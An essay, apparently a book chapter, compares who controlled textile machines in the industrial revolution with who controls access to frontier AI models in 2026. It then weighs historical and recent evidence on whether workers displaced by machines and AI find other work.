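The owner of a machine chooses who may use it and on what terms, much as a licence lets a profession decide who may do its work. In 1780 cotton spinners complained to a parliamentary committee that spinning jennies were "in the Hands of the Poor" but the patent machines were "generally in the Hands of the Rich". Acemoglu and Johnson, who quote the complaint, add that putting machines in factories let owners decide who could use them and how people worked.

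### Jennies in cottages, water-frames in mills

The spinning jenny was a hand-turned machine that spun several threads at once and was small enough to fit in a cottage. Robert Allen puts the price of one with 24 spindles at about 70 shillings in the 1770s, or two or three months' pay for a farm labourer. According to *James Ogden on the introduction of machines into the Manchester cotton industry*, an account from 1783, country people at first thought twelve spindles was a lot. In the same account, adults found the posture awkward, but children aged nine to twelve managed the machines easily and earned good money for poor families.

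Ogden also thought the jenny had freed weavers from the "insolence of spinners", who could make demands when yarn was scarce. So even when poor families could own a machine, other poor people lost bargaining power because of it. Lancashire workers seem to have judged spinning machines partly by size. During riots in 1779 they generally spared jennies with about twenty spindles and broke the larger ones, which were workshop machines.

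Richard Arkwright's water-frame, patented in 1769, needed a water wheel and a mill. A 1788 estimate put the average cost of a water-powered cotton mill at about £5,000, enough to buy 1,400 small jennies. Chapman (1904) wrote in *The Lancashire Cotton Industry* that the jenny "simply multiplied human hands", whereas the water-frame replaced human skill.

The historian Maxine Berg argues that the water-frame began as a small machine that a person could turn by hand at home, and that Arkwright then refused to license it to anyone without a thousand-spindle mill. Water power would probably have drawn spinning into mills anyway, but in the meantime the patent let Arkwright choose who entered the trade and charge them for it.

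Arkwright may not have deserved the patent. *Edward Baines on the Mechanization of Spinning*, an extract from a history of 1835, credits John Wyatt of Birmingham with the idea of spinning by rollers, which Wyatt's partner Lewis Paul had patented in 1738. In 1785, after rival manufacturers challenged Arkwright, a court cancelled the last patent he relied on. Anyone could then build his machines, but they still needed the money for a mill. Other mill owners, weavers and buyers of cheap yarn gained from the judgment, but cottage spinners did not, because the new mills competed with them too.

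Small owners lasted longer in the woollen trade than in cotton. *The Industrial Revolution* mentions a journeyman in 1806 who kept two looms and a jenny in his own house. In September 1818, a cotton spinner complained in a letter to the radical journal *Black Dwarf* that steam-powered machines had put an end to the "little masters", who had once needed only a small capital to buy a few machines and hire a few hands. The website Songs from the Age of Steam quotes the passage.

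### Frames for rent

A stocking frame was also small enough to keep in a cottage, but most framework knitters rented theirs. Suppose a frame cost £15 and rented for a shilling a week. The owner would receive £2 12s a year, or 17 per cent of the price, whether or not the stockings sold.

Rent also gave owners a reason to let out more frames than the work required. If a hosier had enough work for 50 knitters but spread it over 100 frames, he collected £5 a week in rent instead of £2 10s. Each knitter then had half a week's work but owed a full week's rent. Binfield notes that frame rents were among the issues in the public negotiations of December 1811, which failed to return them to their earlier level.

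A hosier who rented out frames could therefore make more money by letting people into the trade on bad terms than by keeping them out. The same is usually true of a company that charges for AI, since it earns more when it has more customers.

### Agreements among employers

A worker who disliked one owner's terms could try another, unless the owners had agreed to prevent it. Adam Smith wrote in 1776 that masters everywhere had a "tacit, but constant and uniform combination" not to raise wages. The spinner in *Black Dwarf* described a more formal agreement that began at Stockport in 1802. The great masters around Manchester would not hire a man until they had checked that his last employer had discharged him. The little masters were not part of the agreement, so a spinner who walked out could still look for work with them. But fewer of them remained each year, which worsened his alternatives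 and lowered the wage he could bargain for. The spinner's letter dates from the year of a large spinners' strike, and he had reason to make the masters look bad.

Under the Combination Acts of 1799 and 1800, magistrates could jail workers for up to three months for joining together to raise wages or shorten hours. The second Act also banned employers from combining to cut wages, but the penalty was only a £20 fine. Sidney and Beatrice Webb, the historians of trade unionism, wrote that thousands of journeymen had been punished for combining and that they knew of no employer who had been. Later historians have found that prosecutors often used older laws instead of the Combination Acts, though these also affected mainly workers.

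Equal enforcement would still have favoured employers, because their agreements were harder to detect. Ten mill owners could fix a wage over dinner and leave no evidence, while several hundred spinners had to hold meetings and collect money.

### What keeps AI rivals out, and what lets them in

The closest thing to a mill in AI is the computing power needed to train a leading model. Cravath's *AI Industry Developments Newsletter* (2026) reports that the Chinese developer DeepSeek raised $7.4 billion in its first funding round, and that Prometheus, Jeff Bezos's AI company, raised $12 billion. A new company without billions of dollars has little chance of catching the leaders.

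Developers can also keep their strongest models for themselves or a few partners, and their terms of use may restrict everyone else. OpenAI, for example, has long forbidden customers from using its models' output to develop competing models. The ban matters because a smaller company can save a lot of money by training a model on a stronger model's answers.

Open-weight models weaken firms' control over access. The Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November 2026. A month later, the model led the open-weight models on an index kept by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). Developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, as Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. Moonshot therefore had to limit misuse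 before release, so it removed material on cyberattacks from the training data. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent. The previous model had scored 33 per cent.

Having a model's weights is not quite like owning a frame, because the largest models need several data-centre chips to run and a freelancer would still have to rent the hardware. But any hosting company with enough chips can offer the same model, so the freelancer is like a knitter in a town with many competing frame owners.

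Even a weaker open-weight model limits what the owner of a better one can charge. In the earlier consulting example, a developer without rivals could charge $800 for a draft that took the analyst four hours, or $200, to correct. Suppose an open-weight model writes a draft for $20, but the analyst needs six hours, or $300, to correct it. The firm can then produce each report for $320 with the open model, so it will pay no more than $120 for the better draft. The rapid fall in AI prices has a similar effect, since last year's best model soon becomes a cheap alternative.

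The American government might find it hard to cut off access to open-weight models. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, argues that a series of Supreme Court rulings has left it little legal room to regulate them. Khawam thinks export controls can still reduce the risks, but only if officials apply them at the right points.

### The restrictions of 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to offer to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that the model had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw had gone unnoticed for 27 years in a system known for its security. Anthropic expected other developers' models to be able to find such flaws soon, and it wanted defenders to fix them first.

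Anthropic therefore gave the model to eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. It added about 150 more in June. By then the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order letting developers volunteer their most advanced models for security vetting, for up to a month before release. Ten days later the administration ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using two new models, Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Fable 5 was a more limited version of Mythos 5 that the company had released widely that week. ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) reports that Anthropic withdrew both models and complained that the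 government had not specified its security concerns. Stanciuc's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (2026) reports that customers began to get them back on 1 July.

At the government's request, OpenAI first released the strongest version of GPT-5.6 to about 20 partners that Washington had approved (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 Sol to 20 government-approved partners in restricted preview*). Its chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly told staff that the government was "approving access customer by customer" (McNeal, 2026, *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*). In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI argued that this process should not become the long-term default because it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including those defending against cyberattacks. The public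 release came on 9 July, thirteen days after the limited one, according to Stan's *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 after US government approval* (2026).

The American news channel CNBC reported in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) that officials were taking over deciding who got early access to the newest models. A White House official denied that the government approved private companies' releases.

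### Security and the protection of incumbents

The security case for restricting Mythos Preview was strong, because an attacker who finds a flaw in a browser before the browser's maker does can put all its users at risk. The June order is harder to judge because the government did not explain it publicly. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, accepts that the order may have been legitimate but objects that the administration finished its "voluntary framework" for new models in August and then kept it secret. In October, outsiders did not know which models the framework covered, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner 2026).

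The system also has critics on the right. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argues that voluntary testing had in practice become compulsory approval. AEI's *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* warns that government licensing can become a "competitive moat" that protects established companies. A large developer can keep staff in Washington to negotiate a release, while a new one may run out of money waiting for permission.

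Restricting access can also protect the companies that get it early. Two of Anthropic's first partners, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, sell security software, and smaller competitors could not use the model to improve their products. But the partners' repairs helped everyone who used the software. Anthropic also promised up to $100 million of free use and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. After the free use, partners were to pay $25 for each million tokens (roughly, pieces of words) they put into the model and $125 for each million it produced. OpenAI charged $5 and $30 for the strongest version of GPT-5.6. Anthropic's higher price could reflect scarcity, a model that costs more to provide, or both.

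The June order is a poor example of incumbents protecting themselves, because it took an incumbent's main new product off the market. The greater danger with such an order is favouritism. The Center for American Progress points out that a president could block one company's model while allowing a competitor to release its own. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggests that something like this may have happened, because the administration had been feuding with Anthropic over military uses of Claude. This is a guess about motive, and the government's later request to OpenAI is some evidence against it.

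Most of these rules don't apply to foreign developers. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) argues that the restrictions could help Chinese companies sell competing models. If so, the restrictions would protect established American companies from new American competitors but not from Chinese ones such as Moonshot.

In October 2026 Anthropic let security professionals apply for one of three levels of access to its most capable models. This is fairer than choosing partners privately, because outsiders can apply. But it also lets a company decide who counts as a qualified security professional, which is normally the job of a licensing board. A small firm that Anthropic turns down has no obvious place to appeal.

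### The suit over slowing down

On 18 September 2026 four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google. They argue that the companies illegally agreed to slow AI development, which would make subscriptions less valuable. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), the plaintiffs date most of the alleged coordination to 12 September. That day Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on the industry to slow down together, and leaders of the other three companies publicly agreed with him.

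Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for some conversations about safety. Altman replied that the companies did not need to wait for one. Huamani (2026) explains in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that the plaintiffs do not object if a company slows down by itself. The plaintiffs also cite a July statement in which senior employees of several AI companies described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow".

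Public praise for an essay is weak evidence that companies agreed to slow down. If they did agree, the July statement supports arguments both for and against the agreement. A company that slows down alone loses customers to the others, which is a good reason for companies to act together for safety, but also why customers might want a court to stop them.

Skilled workers may not share the subscribers' interest. A slower pace would give a translator or a junior programmer more time to adjust. Knitters would likewise have welcomed an agreement among hosiers to keep wide frames off stockings. Workers are better protected against employers' agreements than they were in 1818. In 2015 Apple, Google, Intel and Adobe agreed to pay $415 million to settle claims that they had promised not to recruit one another's staff.

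### Two gates, four occupations

Professional rules can keep a worker from serving clients, and so can a lack of access to the machine. How much each matters varies by occupation.

| | Who can exclude whom | Who gains if the professional rule goes | Who gains if access to models opens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician | Licensed doctors can exclude unlicensed people and AI services; AI developers can exclude doctors and hospitals | AI companies, less trained clinicians and perhaps patients | Doctors and small clinics; patients if doctors compete |
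| Software engineer | Employers can refuse to hire; AI developers can exclude engineers and their firms | Nobody, because there is no licence | Independent engineers and small firms, but also employers who want fewer engineers |
| Freelance illustrator | Clients can replace illustrators; copyright gives illustrators some power over copying | Clients and AI companies, if copyright rules weaken | Mostly clients |
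| Mathematician | Journals exclude AI systems as authors; AI developers can exclude mathematicians | AI companies, in credit more than money | Students, amateurs and researchers at poorer universities |

Software engineers have no licensing rules to protect their jobs, and most can already use good AI models. Wider access to the best models would help an engineer who wants to compete with a large company, but it would do little for the graduates whom firms have stopped hiring.

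Illustrators are in the weakest position. Stability AI released the weights of Stable Diffusion, an image model, in 2022, and clients have since been able to make pictures without an illustrator or a subscription. American law gives no copyright in an image made entirely by AI, so some clients still have a reason to hire a person. A publisher that wants to stop others from copying a cartoon character, for instance, needs a human artist to have drawn it. If Congress removed that rule, the publisher would save money and illustrators would lose one of their few remaining advantages.

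For mathematicians, a short delay in access can matter more than the price. A client who needs an illustration in August is hardly affected if a model arrives two weeks late. But only one person or company can be first to prove a theorem, so a developer with an unreleased model can take the credit for solving the best problems before anyone outside the company can use it. Letting journals list the model as an author would make this worse, while earlier access would give mathematicians a fairer chance.

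Both gates apply fully to physicians. Suppose every patient would pay $200 for a diagnosis, the AI costs $5 to run, and a doctor's time to check its answer is worth $35. Suppose also that doctors do not compete on price and no other model can replace this one. The developer and the doctor have $160 to divide between them, and in the table they split it equally.

| | Patient pays | Developer keeps above costs | Doctor keeps above normal pay |
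|---|---|---|---|
| Both gates closed | $200 | $80 | $80 |
| Only the licensing rule goes | $200 | $195 | $0 |
| Only the model opens | $200 | $0 | $160 |
| Both gates open | $5 | $0 | $0 |

If the state drops the licensing rule while one developer controls the only good model, the developer can charge $200, because the patient's alternative is a doctor without AI at the same price. If the model becomes openly available but the licensing rule stays, doctors keep the saving. In both cases the patient still pays $200. If both changes happen, the price falls to $5, or to $40 for a patient who still wants a doctor to check the answer.

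Real patients differ in what they will pay, and then removing one gate does help some of them. Leaving costs aside, suppose that 100 patients a day would use a service if it were free, and that one fewer would do so for each dollar on the price. If the developer and the profession set their fees separately, each earns most by charging

own fee = (100 − the other's fee) ÷ 2

Both therefore charge about $33, and 33 patients a day pay $67 each. A single gatekeeper would charge $50 and serve 50 patients a day. Removing one gatekeeper lowers the price by a quarter but raises the other's daily revenue from $1,111 to $2,500, an increase larger than the removed gatekeeper's entire revenue.

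If several models were equally good at diagnosis, or one of them had open weights, competition would stop any developer from charging much more than the cost of running its model. Patients would then get most of the saving as soon as the law stopped requiring a licensed doctor to make the diagnosis. A state that wants to let AI diagnose patients without a doctor should therefore approve several companies' systems at the same time.

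## Whether displaced workers find other work

If states let several AI systems diagnose patients without a doctor, some doctors would eventually need other work. Many economists expect that other work would exist. They use the term "Luddite fallacy" for the belief that machines reduce the total amount of work for people.

### What the "Luddite fallacy" is

Economists argue that when a machine lets fewer people make the same goods, the savings go to buyers as lower prices, to owners as profit or to the remaining workers as higher pay. Whoever gets the money spends or invests it, and other people find work making what they buy. New technology also creates new tasks, such as building and repairing the machines. Particular jobs disappear, but on this argument the total amount of work does not shrink. The "Luddite fallacy" is to treat the amount of work as fixed, so that any work a machine takes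 over is lost to people for good. The name is unfair to the Luddites, who complained only about their own trades.

The French Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026) applies the same reasoning to AI, which could replace some workers but also increase demand for workers by making them more productive. According to the paper, nobody can yet measure the total effect because AI is too recent and firms still make only modest use of it.

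People often use this argument to reassure workers who are about to lose their jobs, but it doesn't show that those workers will find new ones. Suppose that machines replace 1,000 clerks, and that ten years later there are 1,000 new jobs. If former clerks fill 300 of them and school-leavers fill 700, total work has not shrunk, but 700 clerks have not found new jobs. The argument can therefore be right about the long run even if many of the people who lost their work don't find more. It gives even less reason to expect the displaced trade to keep its workers, which happens only if people buy much more of what the trade makes.

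The money buyers save through automation can also pay for less work when they spend it elsewhere. If they save £1,000 that used to go on knitters' wages, and spend it on goods for which wages make up only 60 per cent of the price, the new spending pays for £600 of work. To employ everyone again, either new tasks have to appear or wages have to fall.

### Where the hand spinners went

Cotton spinning looks like the economists' best historical case. Lancashire workers rioted against spinning machines in 1779, but not afterwards. The historians J. L. and Barbara Hammond, whom Acemoglu and Johnson quote, explained in 1919 that growing trade "soon absorbed" anyone the machines displaced, because they could find work in weaving. They added that many economists of the day came to expect every new machine to be as painless.

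Cotton handloom weaving could not have absorbed most of the displaced spinners. Schneider, in *A Historical Episode of Job-Destroying Technology*, estimates that hand spinning employed about 700,000 people in Britain around 1770, nearly all of them women. That was 8 per cent of the population, and probably more than any other work outside farming. Cotton handloom weaving employed 240,000 people at its height. Even if all of them had once been spinners, they would have made up only about a third of the spinners, and many weavers had come from farms.

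No unemployment statistics exist for these years, so Schneider, an economic historian at Cambridge, used more than 200 written sources that describe what work women could get. Around 1770 the agricultural writer Arthur Young found spinning in more than half of the places he described, and women could get work almost everywhere. In 1797 the social commentator Frederick Eden found only a handful of places where work was scarce or seasonal. Work was much harder to find by 1834, when a royal commission on the Poor Law sent questions to parishes. Of the 1,563 parishes that replied, 14 per cent had no work for women and 34 per cent had little or irregular work. Nineteen per cent had only seasonal work, including some of the parishes already counted.

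Schneider also compared replies from places that Young had visited. More than 40 per cent of these places had reported spinning in Young's time, but none did in the 1830s. Half now reported little or irregular work for women, which only one had reported before.

The Hammonds' account fits the cotton districts until about 1800. Machines replaced cotton spinners first, just as cheap yarn was creating a boom in weaving nearby, and Eden's findings suggest that most places still had work for women. But a woman who had spun wool in Suffolk could not take up cotton weaving without moving to Lancashire, and by the time machines replaced her, weavers' pay was falling. The factories did not need her either. In 1851 less than 1 per cent of the population worked in the factory jobs that the new machines had created, and more than half of those workers were men and boys.

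Other things besides spinning had changed by 1834. The population had nearly doubled, farming had been depressed since the end of the war with France, and threshing machines had taken winter work from farm labourers. Parishes were also explaining the cost of poor relief, which gave them a reason to stress the lack of work. Even so, a number of them blamed the loss of spinning without being asked about it.

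Few of the women who spun in 1770 were still working in 1834, so the parish replies mostly describe their daughters and granddaughters. The evidence therefore counts more heavily against the economists' view, because the damage seems to have outlasted the generation that lost the work. *Technological unemployment in the British industrial revolution* (Schneider, 2023) traces the damage from the 1780s to at least the mid-1830s.

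Parishes reported that women could find no work. Some scholars have argued that women left paid work because they preferred housework or leisure, which may be true of better-off families but doesn't explain these reports. According to Schneider, women's paid employment in Britain did not return to its pre-industrial level until the 1980s, and the loss of spinning was probably an important reason. Schneider accepts that the case is unusual, because few machines replace work done by so many people and output per spinner rose more than a hundredfold between 1760 and 1830.

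### Why weavers kept weaving

By 1820 the average handloom weaver earned less than a farm labourer, but there were still about 240,000 weavers in 1831. It is hard to explain why so many stayed if other work was available.

One reason is that the power loom created few jobs, as Knowable Magazine points out, and mill owners gave those mostly to women and young people. Another is that weaving employed whole families. The family of six near Colne, whose income had fallen so far, still earned 12 shillings a week in 1833, while a farm labourer earned about 11 shillings. If the family had moved to a farming parish where women could find no work, the father's wage would have been most of its income, and it would have been no better off. It might also have lost any poor relief it received, because families could normally claim relief only from their home parish.

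Weavers did eventually leave the trade, and their number fell by 105,000 between 1831 and 1839. If one in thirty had died or retired each year and nobody had replaced them, the fall would have been about 57,000, so nearly 50,000 more must have left for other work or for no work at all. Wages across the country began to rise steadily in the same decade.

Schneider counts Joel Mokyr among those who doubt that technology has ever caused long-term mass unemployment, but Mokyr accepts that wages took a long time to rise. In a passage that Acemoglu and Johnson quote, Mokyr, Vickers and Ziebarth wrote that wages did eventually reflect the great rise in productivity, though by many estimates this took longer than an average working lifetime. The economists' argument was right about wages in the long run, but the increase came too late to help a weaver who needed better-paid work in 1820.

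### Young workers and AI

So far AI seems to have most affected people who have not yet started work. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from the payroll company ADP covering 3.5 to 5 million American employees a month. They sorted occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks a language model could do. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, the number of 22- to 25-year-olds working in the two most exposed groups fell by about 11 per cent, while the number in the other three rose by about 10 per cent.

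0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81

Employment of young people in exposed jobs was therefore 19 per cent lower than it would have been if it had kept pace with the rest. Experienced workers showed no such gap. Across all ages, employment in the most exposed fifth of jobs still grew by about 4 per cent.

If somebody who would have become a programmer becomes an electrician instead, exposed employment falls and other employment rises. Both changes widen the gap, so 19 per cent does not mean that a fifth of these young people are out of work. Total employment in this age group fell by about 2 per cent, which implies that roughly 57 in every 100 young workers had exposed jobs at the start. By June 2026, for every 100 original workers, there were about six fewer people in exposed jobs and four more in other jobs. Other jobs made up for about two-thirds of the loss, which gives some support to the economists'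 argument. But employment grew in every older age group, by as much as 11 per cent, and these figures don't show whether the other jobs were as good.

When there were too many handloom weavers, piece rates fell for all of them and newcomers kept arriving. American firms today have instead cut hiring and left base pay alone, so most of the loss has fallen on people looking for a first job and little on those already employed.

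The best evidence that AI caused the employment gap for young workers is that they have lost ground mainly in jobs where users of Anthropic's Claude tend to hand over whole tasks. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, also reports that the losses are in jobs that rely on knowledge people can write down, while experienced workers have gained in jobs that people learn by practice. The paper does not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap.

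This evidence is open to doubt. Jobs more and less exposed to AI had already diverged at times before ChatGPT, particularly around the pandemic. The gap shrinks after adjusting for the education each occupation requires, and it is smaller in national surveys. The payroll sample also has few small firms. Iscenko and Millet (2026) argue that an earlier version of these figures was wrongly read as an effect of AI. Rising interest rates are another possible explanation, but the gap kept widening long after rates peaked, from 15 per cent in July 2025 to 19 per cent a year later. Raymond and Dillon's study of firms that adopted Copilot is better evidence of AI's effects, though only on technical workers.

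### Fewer people joining, fewer people leaving

French employers have also hired fewer young people. Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues studied people joining and leaving permanent jobs between January 2019 and March 2026 in *Generative AI* (Banque de France, October 2026). They used a language model to rate how far AI could do the tasks in each occupation, allowing for expertise, physical presence and human contact. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* reports that hires of people aged 21 to 29 fell by 28 per cent in the occupations most exposed to AI and 7.5 per cent in the least exposed. The difference was smaller for older workers, according to Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* (2026).

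Yet firms that used AI heavily did not employ significantly more or fewer people than other firms. Both findings can be true because the number of young people leaving exposed jobs also fell, by 23 per cent. If an employer with 1,000 young staff used to have 300 people join and 300 leave each year, it would now have 216 join and 231 leave. Its workforce would shrink by only 15, but 84 fewer young people would get a job there. Some of the fall in hiring may have happened because fewer people left, so there were fewer vacancies to fill.

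The Canadian evidence is less worrying. MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* covers a November 2026 Statistics Canada study. The news site Head Topics reported that month that youth hiring had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI. An earlier Statistics Canada paper, *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (2026), found that employment had generally grown in both exposed and unexposed jobs. The Bank of Canada found that unemployed people had more trouble getting work in highly exposed occupations, but that those occupations were losing workers at much the same rate as others. It measured this from 2019, three years before ChatGPT, so AI can't explain all of it.

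AlphaGalileo's *Generative AI is making it harder for young people* describes work by Swedish researchers, who used records of their country's whole workforce. Their result lies between the American and Canadian ones.

| Country | What researchers counted | In exposed jobs | Data end |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Employment, ages 22–25 | 19% lower than if it had kept pace with less exposed jobs | June 2026 |
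| Sweden | Employment, ages 22–25 | 6.5% fall relative to less exposed jobs at the same employer | June 2025 |
| France | Permanent hires, ages 21–29 | Down 28%, against 7.5% in the least exposed jobs | March 2026 |
| Canada | Employment | Generally grew, as in other jobs | December 2025 |

Much of the disagreement arises because the researchers counted different things. Hiring responds quickly, while total employment changes slowly because most people keep their jobs. The Swedish comparison also leaves out any effect on firms that shrank as a whole, and its data stop a year before the American data. Comparing exposed and unexposed jobs can also miss hardship that affects both. If a weak economy cuts youth hiring by a quarter in both, the comparison will show no gap.

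Most of these studies are weakened by a lack of data on which workers or employers have used AI. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* explains that researchers typically match a rating of each occupation's exposure to AI with records of how many people work in it. Studies of two countries can therefore get different results for occupations with the same rating because firms in each country use AI differently.

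*After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026 by the workforce data firm Revelio Labs, comes closer than these figures to showing what happens to people who lose their work. Call-centre employment was 5.3 per cent below its December 2023 peak. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the spread of AI chatbots. In the middle-income countries that Revelio studied, half of the workers who left call-centre jobs took other jobs in customer service, sales or offices, usually for less pay. These workers presumably include some who left by choice. The decline is not universal. *The Straits Times* reported in November that the Philippine industry association counted about 60,000 more workers in 2025.

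### When the machine can learn the next job too

Customer service, sales and office work are also jobs that AI may learn to do. A power loom could only weave, so it did not threaten a weaver who found work on a building site. But an AI model that improves at answering customers may improve at bookkeeping and translation at the same time, so a displaced worker's next job may be disappearing too.

Something like this happened to the spinners, but slowly. Those who took up weaving in the 1780s had twenty years or more before pay collapsed, which was long enough to make learning to weave worthwhile.

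AI might take over a new job before the worker has earned back the cost of training for it. Consider a translator who could take a shop job at $35,000 a year or train for two years for a job that pays $55,000. Even if the course is free, training costs her $70,000 in lost wages, and she needs three and a half years in the new job to earn that back. If AI takes over the job after she has done it for three years, she would have done better in the shop. People who expect this may sensibly decide not to retrain.

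Ricardo saw that the economists' argument depends on machines leaving something for people to do. In 1817 he assured John Barton that no new machine "entirely supersedes the use of the labor of man", according to Acemoglu and Johnson. Four years later he imagined a world in which machines did all the work. Buyers there would still spend what they saved, but machines would also make whatever they bought.

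AI is still some way from that point, but it is getting closer quickly. In October 2025 Mazeika and colleagues introduced the *Remote Labor Index*, which gives AI agents freelance projects that clients had paid people to do and counts how often the result is at least as good as the professional's. The best agent scored 2.5 per cent. In November 2026 Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Fable 5.2 had scored 41.3 per cent. The projects come as finished briefs and can be done entirely on a computer, so the score is weak evidence of how well AI would do at nursing or plumbing, or at the parts of office work that involve finding out what a client wants.

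Forecasters disagree about how soon AI will do the rest. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026, the AI Futures Project gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Later that month, in a debate on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median date of 2040 for full automation. The dates differ partly because the forecasts cover different events, and firms may take years to use an AI that already beats their experts.

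The AI Futures Project's dates are very early, but when Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of recent forecasts in October 2026, he concluded that almost everyone had expected too little progress. The choice of forecast matters most to older workers. On Erdil's dates, someone who is 55 now has a good chance of retiring first, since they would be 69 in 2040. Someone who is 25 now would be 39, with most of their career still ahead, so even the slower forecast is a serious problem for a graduate choosing a profession.

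### What might still be left for people

Some work may keep its value because customers want a person to do it. Anton Korinek told Knowable Magazine that displaced workers might, for a time, train for jobs that need "authentic human connection". The magazine's examples are psychotherapists, childcare providers and religious counsellors. People who save money because of AI could spend it on such services, as the economists' argument requires.

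These jobs may not support many people. Childcare, like weaving, is fairly easy to enter, so pay could fall if many displaced office workers took it up. Psychotherapy takes longer to learn, which would protect pay, but fewer displaced workers could move into it. It is also hard to predict where customers will insist on a person, since many put up with a chatbot when they need help with a bill.

Other economists rely on comparative advantage, the principle that people can usefully do whatever work requires them to give up the least other work, even if a machine is better at everything. Suppose an hour of computing can produce 20 reports or 4 lesson plans, and an hour of a person's time can produce 1 report or half a lesson plan. Each lesson plan then uses computing time that could have produced five reports, or a person's time that could have produced only two. As long as computing is scarce,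 more gets done if the person writes lesson plans.

So there is always some work for people, but not necessarily at a wage they can live on. An employer will not pay a person more than the computing needed to do the same work:

highest hourly wage = lesson plans a person writes in an hour × cost of an hour's computing ÷ lesson plans the computer writes in an hour

If computing costs $400 an hour, the limit is 0.5 × 400 ÷ 4, or $50. At $40 an hour, the limit is $5. Horses presumably still had a comparative advantage at some kind of work after tractors arrived, but that work was worth less than the cost of feeding them.

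The outcome then depends on how scarce computing remains. AI developers have been paying high prices for extra capacity, which supports the hopeful view. But the price of a given level of AI performance has been falling 13-fold a year, and one more year at that rate would cut the $50 limit to below $4. A low wage would be easier to live on if AI had also made most goods cheap, though land for housing would still be scarce.

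The strongest reason to expect gradual change is that firms take time to adopt new machines. Britain took twenty years to go from 2,400 power looms to 100,000. If 3 per cent of the people in an occupation retire or leave each year and nobody new comes in, it can shrink by about a quarter in ten years without anyone losing a job.

People kept taking up handloom weaving for years after pay had started to fall. Slow adoption helps most when young people can see which jobs are declining before they train for them. In a 2025 survey that DG Trésor cites, 62 per cent of French people said AI put jobs at risk. Today's students have more warning than the weavers' children did, but they can't tell from a general warning which jobs will last.
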